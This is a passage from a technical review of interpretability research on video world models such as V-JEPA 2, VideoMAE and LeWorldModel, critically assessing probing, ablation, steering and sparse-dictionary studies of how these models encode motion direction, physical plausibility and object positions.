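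Removing (1, 0) instead would leave only k, so one removal would be enough. That vector is the covariance between the latent state and the cup's position. In any latent space, a least-squares probe works only if the state covaries with its target. Each target number has one covariance vector, and once that vector is removed, no linear probe can do better than guessing the average. For cos θ and sin θ, removing two vectors is enough. A count of 40 therefore shows that V-JEPA 2 encodes direction redundantly, in features that also vary with other things, but it doesn't show that direction is a 40-dimensional quantity.

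The reported number of dimensions also varies with the set-up. At layer 8 of the Large model, the paper reports 136 dimensions in one appendix, but the probes in its steering experiment failed after 25 rounds, or 50 dimensions.

Some of the later probes may be detecting the ball's position rather than its motion, because a ball that rolls to the right tends to end up on the right. Based on the speeds and starting positions in the dataset, the ball's average position over the clip explains about a third of the variance in its direction of motion, and its position in the last frame explains about 60 per cent, provided that it stays in view. Both figures exceed the thresholds at which the procedure stops (the paper uses 0.1 in one place and 0.3 in another), so directions that encode position could increase the count.

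This shortcut also affected a similar test in *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), where the object's first position was enough to identify its direction of motion. A linear probe for direction scored 98.8 on V-JEPA and 97.4 on SigLIP, an image encoder that doesn't represent the order of frames. Shortcuts are less useful for telling whether a video runs forwards or backwards. On that task, V-JEPA scored 80.8, while SigLIP and VideoMAE, a video model trained to reconstruct pixels, both scored about 65.

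### Angles between the two subspaces

A physics engine would use the ball's direction to judge whether its path is possible. Joseph and colleagues looked for signs that V-JEPA 2 does this by comparing the subspaces used by the direction and plausibility probes. Principal angles measure how close two subspaces are, from 0° if they coincide to 90° if they are perpendicular. The average angles were 69° to 83°, and the direction subspace was closer to the plausibility subspace than the speed subspace was. Joseph and colleagues take these results to rule out a shared representation.

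The angles follow almost entirely from the sizes of the subspaces. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, a random subspace of k dimensions contains on average k/1024 of any vector's squared length. For the 136 direction dimensions at layer 8, that is 13 per cent, or an angle of about 69°, and for the 28 speed dimensions it is 3 per cent, or about 81°. The measured angles were 69.1° and 80.7°. Direction appears closer to plausibility than speed does only because its subspace is bigger. The paper notes that the overlaps match the random baseline.

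Chance-level overlap means that the plausibility probes do not simply use the direction features again, but V-JEPA 2 could still compute plausibility from direction. Suppose a ball moves left or right, coded as −1 or +1, before and after it passes behind a screen, and a reversal is impossible. The motion is plausible if the product of the two codes is +1 and implausible if it is −1. If the four combinations are equally common, this product is uncorrelated with each code, so a model that computes it from direction could store the result along a perpendicular axis.

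The direction probes were trained on rolling balls and the plausibility probes on IntPhys, but there is no comparison of direction probes trained on two different datasets. If those were also 70° apart, the angle between direction and plausibility would mean very little.

### Blocking local attention

An ablation experiment tested which computations matter by blocking part of the attention in the Physics Emergence Zone. This region has an unusual mixture of attention heads (parallel units that each combine information differently), some attending mainly to nearby blocks and others to distant ones. The ablation stops each block from attending to others within a given distance in space, time or both, and redistributes its attention among the rest. The clip has eight time steps of two frames each.

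| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Plausibility (% correct) | ImageNet (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2 | 33.3 |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| 3 patches and 1 time step together | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Performance falls on both physical tasks but hardly changes on photograph classification, and Joseph and colleagues infer that a shared mechanism supports both physical tasks. The table only weakly supports this inference. Blocking three time steps reduces plausibility judgments to chance but leaves direction quite readable. The combined ablation makes direction unreadable, while plausibility accuracy stays well above 50 per cent. If plausibility depended on the direction code, we would expect plausibility accuracy to be lowest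 under the combined ablation. This is better evidence than the angles are that direction and plausibility are partly separate.

Some of these ablations are also broader than "local" suggests. Blocking everything within three time steps removes 44 of the 64 possible pairings between time steps, and blocking only one step had little effect. The researchers report no matching ablation in layers outside the Physics Emergence Zone, so ablating those layers might do just as much damage.

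### Changing the decoded direction

In the last experiment, the researchers tried to edit the latent state at layer 8 of the Large model so that the ball's direction would read as 90° in every video. They adjusted the state within the subspace of the direction probes until all the probes gave that angle. The error stayed above 80° when they used a single probe and fell below 0.5° when they used all of them. The main text presents this as proof that controlling direction takes dozens of dimensions.

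The 0.5° figure is hard to interpret because the edit solves for a state in which the steering probes output the target angle. An appendix reports a fairer test, using an evaluation probe trained on separate videos. The average distance between this probe's output and the target fell from 82.9° without steering to 11.9° with 20 steering probes. With one to five steering probes, the error stayed above 50°. On unedited videos, the evaluation probe's error was 4.9°, so the edit works, but less precisely than 0.5° implies.

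A much simpler edit might work as well. The difference between the average latent state of balls rolling at 90° and that of balls rolling at 0° could be added to the latent state of a video of a ball rolling at 0°. Every linear probe's average reading on the edited states would then match its average reading for balls at 90°. This edit needs only one vector for each starting direction. Joseph and colleagues steered along the weights of their probes, which can be the wrong direction for an edit when a model's features are correlated, as they were for the cup stored in c + k. Their result shows that steering along a few probe directions is not enough, but it doesn't rule out every small edit.

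The edits were evaluated with another probe at the same layer. Nobody ran the edited states through the rest of the model to see whether V-JEPA 2 would then predict a ball in a different place. Later steering studies address this question.

### The same transition in a model that predicts pixels

The largest version of VideoMAE-v2, which learns by reconstructing hidden pixels, shows a similar transition at about the same depth, but the smaller versions do not show it reliably. Predicting latent states is therefore not necessary for the transition. Model size, training data and the transformer architecture could all contribute, and the study wasn't designed to separate their effects.

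This need not conflict with Garrido and colleagues' finding that pixel prediction fell short in the surprise test, because that test measures prediction error rather than what the encoder contains. A pixel model may encode that a ball has vanished even when shadows and textures dominate its prediction error. If so, both kinds of model contain this information, and a JEPA's advantage is that its prediction error reflects it.

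### What other groups found

No other study discussed here repeats the rolling-ball experiments, but three have retested the plausibility results with different models or videos. Alam probed the small base version of the original VideoMAE on IntPhys. Accuracy was already 69.8 per cent in the first layer and peaked at 70.1 per cent in the sixth, so there was no jump. Alam calls this consistent with the one-third pattern. That claim goes too far, but the result does agree with the finding that small pixel-trained models lack a clear transition. Repeated probing exhausted the plausibility signal after two or three directions instead of about 20. The signal was weaker to begin with, which is another reason not to treat such counts as a property of plausibility itself.

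The other two studies used IntPhys2, a harder benchmark with more varied scenes, and reached different conclusions. In *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes stayed near chance at every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. The paper shares two authors with the study by Joseph and colleagues, so it isn't fully independent, but it limits the earlier result considerably. The high accuracy on IntPhys may depend on how simple those scenes are.

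*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) did find a signal. The researchers compared linear probes on averaged vectors with attentive probes, which receive every block separately and can combine them nonlinearly. They tested both on IntPhys2 and on MVP, a benchmark of nearly identical video pairs with opposite answers. The scores are the percentages of scenes or pairs in which the probe got every comparison right. Random guessing would score about 17 on IntPhys2 and 25 on MVP.

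| Model | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |

The two studies' results may differ because of how they were scored. Punzo and colleagues compared possible and impossible versions of the same scene, so anything the versions share cancels out. Musa and colleagues ranked all videos together, so differences between scenes could hide a weak signal. The IntPhys2 scores in the table are also rough because they come from only 51 test scenes.

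Neither pretraining method wins overall, which agrees with the comparison by Joseph and colleagues. The large gap between linear and attentive probes on MVP is less encouraging for interpretability. Either the encoder stores plausibility in a form that averaging and linear probes miss, or the attentive probe works out part of the answer itself. Punzo and colleagues tried to rule out the second possibility by training the attentive probe on random labels, and its score collapsed. This doesn't rule it out, because no probe can generalise from random labels, however much it computes. Training the same probe on an untrained encoder would have been a better control.

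Shuffling the frames cut V-JEPA 2's attentive-probe score on MVP by about 30 percentage points, so the probe relies partly on the order of events. Shuffling made no difference to the attentive-probe score of the newer V-JEPA 2.1 on IntPhys2, which suggests that some of the model's apparent knowledge of physics on that benchmark has little to do with motion.

The retests give more support to the finding that early layers are weak than to the finding that scores decline at the end. With a small neural network as the probe, V-JEPA 2's score on MVP rose from 52 per cent a quarter of the way through the network to 86 per cent at the last layer. Linear probes also scored best at the last layer on both benchmarks. Punzo and colleagues probed only four depths, so they could not have located a jump at one third. Musa and colleagues found that 15 kinds of camera motion, many of which differ only in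 direction, were largely readable after a fifth of the network. That is earlier than for the direction of a rolling ball, perhaps because a moving camera shifts the whole image, so averaging over blocks preserves the signal.

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2026 with a revised abstract. The abstract now describes the representations as "brain-like" and compares the late appearance of direction to the step from the first visual area of the primate brain to one specialised in motion. It no longer mentions the decline towards the output. It still argues against compact variables of the kind a physics engine would store, which is the claim that the probing and steering results support least. Those results indicate that speed and direction are linearly readable from V-JEPA 2 when a single ball rolls across an empty floor.

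## Attempts to change what a video model represents

A linear probe can read a ball's direction of motion from V-JEPA 2, but the rest of the network may not use this information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a mismatch between what probes could read and what affected the answer in a vision transformer they had fine-tuned to count black shapes. The model has a vector for each image patch and one extra vector, the CLS token, from which it produces its answer. In the final layers, a probe could recover the count from the vector of a single occupied patch with over 90 per cent accuracy, yet replacing that vector did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from the vectors of occupied patches, but replacing one of these vectors could change the answer from one to two.

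The final-layer result follows partly from the architecture, since patch vectors in the last layer have no route to the answer. A probe's accuracy gives no hint of this. Testing for use requires an edit to the internal state, and researchers have three main ways to make one:

- Ablation removes part of the state, for example by setting its component along one direction to zero.
- Activation patching copies part of the state from the model's run on one input into its run on another. If a vector from a two-object image turns the answer for a one-object image into "two", that vector affects the count.
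- Steering adds a concept vector, which is a direction associated with some concept. It can be the weights of a linear probe, or the difference between the average states of two groups of examples.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a patch can succeed even if the patched variable is not the only cause of a behaviour, and can fail even if the variable is relevant. It recommends adding controls, such as patches from unrelated states. An edit that changes only a probe's output shows that the state has changed, but not that the model's predictions depend on the change.

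### Removing motion direction from V-JEPA 2

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, a study on the ICML 2026 website, edits the frozen encoder of V-JEPA 2 Large and tests it on 400 synthetic clips of motion in eight directions. The researchers looked for where the encoder stores direction by combining a sparse linear probe, principal component analysis within each class, and differences between class averages. They then ran three families of interventions with four matched controls.

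A probe identified the direction with 96 per cent accuracy at layer 4 and 100 per cent by layer 7. Layer 7 of 24 is close to the transition Joseph and colleagues reported, a third of the way through the encoder. The probe may have done well before that point because choosing among eight options is easier than predicting an angle.

Ablating the direction subspace at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of ablating random directions. This rules out the possibility that any small removal would do as much damage, but random directions are a weak control. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, a random direction contains on average about a thousandth of the variance, so removing it changes very little. Removing a high-variance direction could have a much larger effect even if that direction encoded something unrelated, such as brightness. A stricter control would remove directions that have the same variance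 as the direction subspace but encode something else.

The abstract reports the effect only as a ratio, without the quantity used to compute it. An encoder does not output a direction of motion, so an effect on direction must be measured in later activations or in a readout. Because the interventions act on the encoder, the ratio also doesn't show that V-JEPA 2's predictor would predict a different position for the object.

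The study introduces two scores for portability, meaning whether a subspace found in one setting still works in another. The subspace alignment score (SAS) measures how closely the subspaces found in the two settings coincide, and the retained causal effect (RCE) measures how much of the intervention's effect survives the change of setting. A value of 1 means full alignment for SAS and no loss of effect for RCE. The researchers report an SAS of 0.35 and an RCE of 0.99, and conclude from these that causal structure is "far more stable than its geometric embedding".

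A simpler possible explanation is that the important direction has not moved, and the alignment is low only because the subspaces also contain surplus directions that differ. For example, if two three-dimensional subspaces share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular, their alignment, measured by the average squared cosine, is one third. But if the shared direction carries the whole effect, ablating either subspace does the same damage, and the retained effect is 1.

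An alignment of 0.35 is hard to judge without knowing the size of the subspaces, as with the angles that Joseph and colleagues measured. On the squared-cosine measure, two random subspaces of seven dimensions would score about 0.007, while two random subspaces that each filled 57 per cent of the space would score 0.57. The study describes the direction subspace as occupying 57 per cent of the latent dimensions. This probably means that 57 per cent of the coordinates have a nonzero weight in the sparse probe, a figure that depends on the choice of axes. The averages of eight classes differ along at most seven dimensions, even if those dimensions involve many more coordinates.

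The ablation effect was 54 times that of the random control in the larger V-JEPA 2 Huge, but only 5.3 times on real videos from the Kinetics collection. The researchers also report near-perfect alignment between the two model sizes, using canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions that vary together. When there are more coordinates than clips, this method finds perfect correlations even between unrelated datasets, so the alignment is informative only if the researchers first reduced both spaces to a few dimensions.

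### Steering plausibility in VideoMAE

In May 2026, Alam published a steering experiment on the base version of VideoMAE. The concept vector v is the weight vector w of a layer-5 plausibility probe, rescaled to length 1. While the model processed a video, Alam added αv to the vector of every block. A positive α pushes towards "impossible" and a negative α towards "possible".

On 72 test videos, the probe's average probability of "impossible" was 0.595 without steering. It rose to 1.0 at α = 5 and fell to about 0 at α = −5. Alam concludes that the vector shifts the model's physical expectations, but the outcome measure is the probe that supplied the vector. The probe scores an averaged state f as w·f + b, so adding the vector at layer 5 gives

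w·(f + αw/‖w‖) + b = (w·f + b) + α‖w‖

The score rises by the same amount for every video, whatever the probe has learned, so a probe trained on random labels would respond to its own weights just as reliably.

Another test added the vector at one layer at a time, with α = 10. Adding it at any of layers 0 to 5 flipped the classification of every video the probe had called possible, which was 25 per cent of the videos. Adding it at any of layers 6 to 11 flipped none. The probe was applied at layer 5, and the network computes its layers in order, so changes at later layers could not have affected it. Alam nonetheless takes the results as evidence that the relevant representation is localised around layer 5.

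The results for layers 0 to 4 are more informative. A vector added at layer 0 still shifted the layer-5 state partly in the intended direction after five further layers, with a cosine of 0.38. For a vector added at layer 4, the cosine was 0.72. However, Alam steered only towards "impossible", which the probe already tended to predict, and reports no control using random vectors of the same length. A large disturbance of any kind might therefore have produced some of the flips.

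The angles between vectors in the paper add little evidence. The plausibility vector was at 90° to a vector for left–right motion, as expected by chance. Alam treats its 85° angle to a random vector as a sign of semantic structure, but a random vector could make the same angle with a meaningless one. Alam also trained separate vectors for three kinds of violation, which were 76° to 86° apart. Each was trained on a third of an already small training set, and noise alone can increase the angles between such vectors.

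VideoMAE has a decoder that could turn the steered state into pixels and show whether the predicted scene changes. Alam leaves this to future work.

### Moving objects in LeWorldModel

*A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, a blog post by a researcher writing as orikabeli, describes edits to LeWorldModel on Push-T, where a round arm pushes a T-shaped block. This was informal work by one person, who ran it on a laptop, used coding agents for much of the iteration, and scored the edits on ten fixed frames. The post is still useful because it reports the failures in detail.

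The edits changed activations in the 12-layer encoder. To measure the effects, orikabeli trained small neural networks to read the arm's position, the block's position and the block's angle from the encoder's output. These networks had an R² of at least 0.984 on held-out frames. Each edit's selectivity score compares the change in the target quantity with the change in everything else, so an edit that changes everything equally scores about 1.

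Steering along the weights of a linear probe moved the arm by 60 to 340 pixels, and a separately trained image decoder still produced coherent scenes. Steering along the difference between average states was less selective, with a score of about 2. Activation patching, which copied patch vectors from a frame with the arm further left, also moved the arm. Its selectivity reached 5.49, but only after orikabeli chose donor frames in which the block had the same angle.

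Clamping features from sparse autoencoders did not help. These autoencoders rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features, and clamping holds a feature at a chosen value. Only two of the five features that best predicted the block's vertical position mainly tracked it, while the others followed its horizontal position or its distance from the arm. Ablating these features changed other quantities more than the intended one. Larger autoencoders, other layers and clamping several features at once did not fix this. Poor reconstruction was not the problem, since some of these autoencoders reconstructed the activations with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99.

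No method moved the block without moving the arm almost as much. orikabeli argues that the encoder never learned to separate the two because, in the training data, the block moves only when the arm pushes it, and that no later edit can recover the separation. This goes too far, because the encoder processes single frames and the arm can move around a stationary block, so their positions do vary separately. The readouts could not recover both positions so accurately if the latent state did not distinguish them.

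Correlation between the positions could still have spoiled the edits. Suppose that the latent state z is isotropic, as SIGReg intends, and that both positions, scaled to unit variance, are linear in it, with weights w_a for the arm and w_b for the block. Both weight vectors then have length 1, and their dot product is r, the correlation between the positions. Steering one unit along w_b moves the block by 1 and the arm by r. The corrected edit

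w_b − r w_a

moves the arm by r − r = 0 and the block by 1 − r². Even at r = 0.9 this would isolate the block, though moving it by a given distance would take an edit 2.3 times as long. The blog does not report trying this correction. It might still fail if the encoding is nonlinear, or if the longer edit produces a state unlike that of any real frame.

Other remedies involve retraining. orikabeli suggests adding training frames in which arms and blocks are placed independently of each other, or using *Causal-JEPA*, which hides whole objects during training so that the model has to infer each one from its surroundings.

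The blog also reports that a linear probe recovered the block's horizontal position with an R² of 0.73 after the first encoder layer, compared with about 0.20 in an untrained network. Selective edits, however, worked only in the last few layers. orikabeli suspects that SIGReg causes this, but the way the edits were measured may explain it. The readouts take the encoder's output, so an early edit passes through more layers that can mix it with other quantities before it is measured.

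Velocity was barely readable anywhere in the encoder and became more readable in the first layer of the predictor, which receives three frames. *Frozen in a Frame* reports the same pattern in single-frame JEPAs. Changing an object's speed in LeWorldModel would therefore require editing the predictor, which the blog does not do.

### One vector or dozens of directions

Alam changed a plausibility score in a small VideoMAE with one vector, while Joseph and colleagues needed about 20 probes, or 40 dimensions, to change the direction of a rolling ball as represented in V-JEPA 2 Large. The variables also differ, since a plausibility score is one number and a direction requires two.

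The most important difference between the two studies is how they measured the outcome. Alam's test only required the plausibility vector to change the output of the probe it came from. On that test, two dimensions would be enough for motion direction, because a single direction probe has two weight vectors, and a suitable combination of them can set its output to any angle. Joseph and colleagues used a harder test, with a separately trained probe. Nobody has tested the plausibility vector that way, so the two results don't conflict.

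In LeWorldModel, repeated probing found about 21 directions for the arm's position, but one vector was enough to change the position the model represented, according to readouts trained separately from that vector. The number of directions found by repeated probing is therefore a poor guide to how many an edit requires.

### Edits that reach a model's predictions

The evidence for all these edits comes from encoder activations and readouts, and none of it shows that an edit changes what a JEPA's predictor forecasts. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) went further with two other kinds of world model, IRIS and DIAMOND, both trained on Atari games. It combined probes with interventions and found that the models use the game-state information that the probes read.

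In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues studied video diffusion models, which generate video by gradually removing noise. They trained linear probes on simulated scenes. Injecting the probe for rolling direction back into the model reversed the ball's motion in the generated video. The probe was fitted to full-resolution activations, so the edit isn't equivalent to adding the same vector at every position. These models also store motion more locally than V-JEPA 2, which copies the ball's direction across the image. In the diffusion models, a region around the ball with only 1 to 2 per cent of the positions gave better readings than the whole frame.

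*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports the most demanding test. It used a recurrent network that keeps a hidden state of 192 numbers and predicts the motion of two colliding discs. Liu and Chen ran the network twice on the same history, once with a disc's actual velocity and once with one velocity component changed, and recorded the difference between the hidden states. They extracted a few main directions from 1,024 such differences and fitted a linear map that computes how far to move the state along each direction to produce a requested change. They then edited the state once and let the model predict 12 further steps without new observations.

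Editing four directions was enough to make the model follow the intended new path. Editing one or two was not, and Liu and Chen did not test three. Four is unsurprising because the two discs have four velocity components in total, although Liu and Chen caution against matching the four directions to four named variables. The procedure passed in two of three newly trained models, which met the criterion set in advance. Random edits of the same size failed in all three.

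Edits to a disc's position failed the controls for specificity, so Liu and Chen could not attribute an improved prediction to the intended change. The velocity result is also limited because the network received noisy measurements of the discs instead of video, and its training data included examples with altered velocities.

LeWorldModel would suit a similar test. A researcher could edit the block's position in the latent state, have the predictor simulate a push, and compare the result with its prediction from a rendered frame showing the block in that position.

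## Finding features without labels

Every linear probe described so far required a named variable, such as "direction of motion", and labelled examples of it, so none could find a variable that nobody had named. Dictionary methods instead start by searching the latent states for recurring patterns. A person then looks at the scenes in which a pattern appears and tries to name it.

### Sparse autoencoders and codebooks

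A sparse autoencoder treats each latent vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, the dictionary. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, used 6,144 directions for vectors of 768 numbers. For a vector x, the encoder computes a strength for every direction, sets negative strengths to zero and keeps only the 64 largest. The decoder adds up those 64 directions, weighted by their strengths, to produce an approximation x̂. Training minimises

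‖x − x̂‖² + α L_aux

where L_aux is an extra term that brings unused directions back into use. Other versions let the number of active directions vary and penalise the sum of the strengths. A direction and its strength together make up a feature.

The dictionary is longer than the vector because a model may represent more things than it has coordinates, which researchers call superposition. A kitchen video could contain any of thousands of objects but shows only a few at a time, so the directions that represent them can overlap without much confusion.

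A codebook is much coarser. It contains K reference vectors c₁ to c_K, and it replaces each latent vector z with the number of the nearest one, its symbol s. The commitment loss,

β‖c_s − z‖²

trains whatever layer sits in front of the codebook to place its output close to the chosen entry. Each entry meanwhile moves towards the average of the vectors assigned to it. One of eight symbols carries at most three bits, whereas a sparse code records which features are active and how strongly.

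Neither loss measures whether a feature is meaningful, so a low loss is not enough to show that the method has worked. In a simulator with known variables, a good feature would follow one variable and ignore the others, and would do this better than a feature from a random dictionary. In a video, it should stay active for as long as the thing it encodes is present. The hardest requirement is that changing the feature changes the model's prediction accordingly. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes such a test for robot policies, in which researchers fix a feature at a large value while the policy runs. *DB-KSVD* (2025) notes that vision has no standard benchmark for evaluating features in these ways.

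### Eight symbols for V-JEPA 2

*Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) attached a codebook to the frozen encoder of V-JEPA 2 Large. The encoder turned 48 videos of archery, bowling, kite flying, high jumping and marching into 75,264 block vectors. A trainable layer reduced each vector from 1,024 numbers to 256 and rescaled it to length 1. Five of the codebook's eight entries stayed in use.

Liu then gave each video the symbol that was most common among its 1,568 blocks, and compared pairs of actions chosen to differ in one physical property. In every category, most videos received the same symbol:

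| Actions | Intended property | Share with the common symbol | Mutual information | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archery, bowling | Grasp angle | 100%, 90% | 0.036 | 0.00012 |
| Kite flying, high jump | Object geometry | 90%, 100% | 0.036 | 0.00012 |
| Archery, marching | Timing of motion | 100%, 70% | 0.117 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |

Mutual information measures how much the symbol reveals about the action, and is zero if it reveals nothing.

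These results come from ten videos per action, so 90 per cent means that one video received a different symbol. Tables with ten videos per action reproduce the published mutual information exactly if the values are in nats, although the stated unit is bits. A chi-squared test gives the p-value of 0.00012 if each of the 20 videos is counted 16 times. If each video is counted once, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 1 for the first two pairs and about 0.21 for marching, so none of the differences is statistically significant. Liu acknowledges that the tests treat blocks from one video as independent and that the effective sample is 9 or 10 videos per action.

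The controls do not help much. Random noise sent through the same system gave a mutual information of almost zero, and Liu reports that the real videos exceeded this by factors of 3.6 million to 11.7 million. Those factors are the real videos' values, 0.036 and 0.117, divided by 10⁻⁸, a constant added to the formula to prevent division by zero. A better control would shuffle the action labels among the real videos, which Liu leaves for later work. In a stability test, each video received the same symbol in all 20 runs, but Liu notes that a system without randomness always gives the same output for the same input.

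Liu interprets the shared symbol as evidence that V-JEPA 2 represents different actions in one compact region, because the actions share physics such as gravity and body movement. But the method itself could have produced this result. The five symbols were almost equally common across individual blocks (an effective number of 4.6), so reducing each video to its most common symbol discarded most of the variation. Moving different vectors closer together in the trainable layer also lowers the commitment loss, much as collapse lowers a JEPA's prediction loss. The codebook did collapse in two of the three settings that Liu tried.

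Even a reliable difference in symbols between archery and bowling videos would not show that a symbol tracks grasp angle, since archery takes place outdoors and bowling indoors. Liu also accepts this and claims only that the symbols distinguish the categories. Testing whether a symbol tracks a named property requires videos in which only that property changes, such as the rolling-ball clips that Joseph and colleagues used for their direction probes.

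### Sparse features of video encoders

No published study appears to have tried sparse autoencoders on V-JEPA 2 or LeJEPA. The blogger orikabeli tried them on LeWorldModel, but clamping the autoencoders' features did not move objects selectively. Dokme and Vishwanath provide more systematic evidence, but from two other encoders, VideoMAE and DINOv2 (which processes frames one at a time).

On 10,000 clips of hand movements, a standard autoencoder explained only 45 per cent of the variance in DINOv2's patch vectors. Its features were also unstable from frame to frame, which makes them less useful for tracking something like a moving cup. The average correlation between a feature's strengths in consecutive frames was 0.277, compared with 0.435 for DINOv2's own coordinates. This is partly because the autoencoder keeps only the 64 largest strengths, so a feature ranked 64th in one frame and 65th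 in the next drops to zero even if the scene has hardly changed.

Dokme and Vishwanath reduced the flicker by adding a loss that favours similar codes at the same place in consecutive frames. One version raised the correlation to 0.462, above that of the original coordinates, but explained only 28 per cent of the variance. The loss relies on objects staying at the same place in the image, so it is least suitable for fast motion or a moving camera.

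It is less clear whether the features correspond to anything a person would name. A linear probe on the standard features identified the action in 19.1 per cent of clips, out of 174 possible actions, compared with 17.4 per cent for the original vectors. However, an autoencoder with random, untrained dictionary directions did as well as a learned one (19.6 and 19.7 per cent). The learned dictionary was much better at reconstruction, so it had captured some structure, but the probe scores are no evidence that its directions are meaningful. On Kinetics, a more varied collection, the standard features lowered accuracy from 33.3 to 28.3 per cent.

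Individual features also showed little sign of representing actions. Among the eight clips that activated a feature most strongly, the most common action appeared in only 1.36 on average, where the minimum is 1. The features may instead represent objects or backgrounds, and Dokme and Vishwanath show one that responds to flat surfaces. On a standard score for whether a feature has a single meaning, VideoMAE got 0.97 and DINOv2 about 0.36. Both got about 0.68 when a third model measured the similarity between clips, so the gap came mostly from the way each encoder measures similarity.

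Dokme and Vishwanath also removed features to see which ones mattered. Zeroing the ten with the largest probe weights in one smoothed version cut accuracy from 20.2 to 10.9 per cent, while zeroing ten random features did not lower it. This shows which features the probe uses, but not what the encoder uses, because the features were removed after the encoder had run.

Dictionary methods may also be wrong to treat concepts as single directions. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of DINO, suggests that concepts may instead be convex regions formed by mixing a few landmark examples. If so, a sparse autoencoder could split one concept into several features.

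### Predictive features in robot models

Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, trained sparse autoencoders on seven robot models. Three were direct policies, which turn images and instructions into actions. The other four also learn to predict the future scene, but two of them, FastWAM and VLA-JEPA, make such predictions only during training. Using features they had checked by hand, Mai and colleagues trained a classifier to sort the rest into memorised features (specific to certain episodes), reactive features (describing the present situation) and predictive features (linked to later states or actions). The table gives percentages of the active features:

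| Model | Latent states | Memorised | Reactive | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | Future | 5.0 | 41.8 | 53.2 |
| LingBot-VA | Current | 10.3 | 72.7 | 17.0 |
| VLA-JEPA | Future | 59.8 | 23.3 | 16.9 |
| VLA-JEPA | Current | 76.0 | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| Cosmos Policy | Future | 80.0 | 14.1 | 5.9 |
| π0.5 (direct policy) | Current | 64.1 | 34.7 | 1.2 |

LingBot-VA predicts the future scene before it selects an action, and more than half of the features in its future states count as predictive. No direct policy had more than 1.2 per cent predictive features. Because direct policies have no future states to analyse, it is fairer to compare current states, where 17.0 per cent of features were predictive in LingBot-VA and 13.2 per cent in VLA-JEPA.

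The label "predictive" may also be too strong, because one of the measures behind it is how closely a feature's direction matches a later latent state. Most of a robot's surroundings stay the same from one moment to the next, so a feature for the table could match later states well without predicting anything. Mai and colleagues describe their evidence as associative, and they did not change any features to see whether the robot acted differently. The high share of memorised features in VLA-JEPA is also a bad sign for finding reusable variables, because a feature tied to a few episodes is unlikely to represent something as general as an object's position.

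### Why new combinations cause errors

A feature that works on familiar scenes can fail when familiar things appear together for the first time. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure to superposition.

Suppose a latent state of two numbers stores how visible a cup, a knife and a spoon are, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The three directions are 120 degrees apart, and no frame shows all three objects. These directions sum to zero, so a linear readout that responds to the cup with +1 must respond to the other two objects with values that add up to −1. If the cup and the spoon never appear together in the training frames, the readout

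cup − spoon

can tell perfectly whether the cup's visibility is above 0.5. Whenever the spoon is visible the cup is absent, and the negative value correctly indicates that. In a new frame with the cup at 0.9 and the spoon at 0.8, the readout gives 0.1 and the probe misses the cup.

A sparse autoencoder can make the same mistake, because its encoder computes each strength as one weighted sum and then removes negative values. This reproduces the cup's visibility exactly in all the training frames and gives 0.1 in the new one. Sparse coding avoids the error by solving a separate problem for each latent state y. Given a dictionary W, it searches for the strengths h that minimise

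½‖y − Wh‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

In the example, adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the state unchanged. If the strengths can't be negative and λ is very small, the search therefore gives the knife a strength of 0, the cup 0.9 and the spoon 0.8.

Sparse coding works well only if its dictionary is accurate. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 50 to 10,000 factors, leaving some combinations of factors out of the training set. With the true dictionary, sparse coding classified about 97 per cent of the new combinations correctly, regardless of the number of factors. With a learned dictionary, it reached 92 per cent with up to 500 factors, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe. With thousands of factors, it no longer learned the right directions and did worse than the probe. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over probes at any number of factors.

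The autoencoders' main problem was their dictionaries, in which many of the directions were wrong. Replacing a trained autoencoder's encoder with the slower search, while keeping its dictionary, therefore barely improved recovery. More data helped sparse coding but not the autoencoders. In a test with 100 factors, sparse coding's one-to-one matching score rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 with 1,000 training examples.

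Sparse coding averaged 95.8 per cent over eight text-classification tasks on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, compared with 95.6 for the linear probe and 94.6 for the sparse autoencoder. These tasks contained no withheld combinations, so all the evidence of failure on such combinations comes from synthetic data.

How far this applies to world models depends on whether they use superposition. A model of Push-T has to track only a few quantities and has enough coordinates to represent each one separately. If its latent state is a linear function of those quantities, and all of them vary across the training frames, a linear probe should also work on new combinations of their values. V-JEPA 2, trained on internet video, may well represent more features than its 1,024 coordinates can keep separate.

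### What a Gaussian latent space hides

Dictionary methods need the latent values to be distributed differently along some directions than others. If a cup is absent from most frames, for example, the values along its direction will mostly be near zero, with a few large ones. An exactly isotropic Gaussian has the same distribution in every direction, so a method that uses only the latent states cannot undo the rotation that *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* leaves undetermined. The Gaussian constraint that makes latent states easy to read with labels therefore also removes the differences that dictionary methods rely on.

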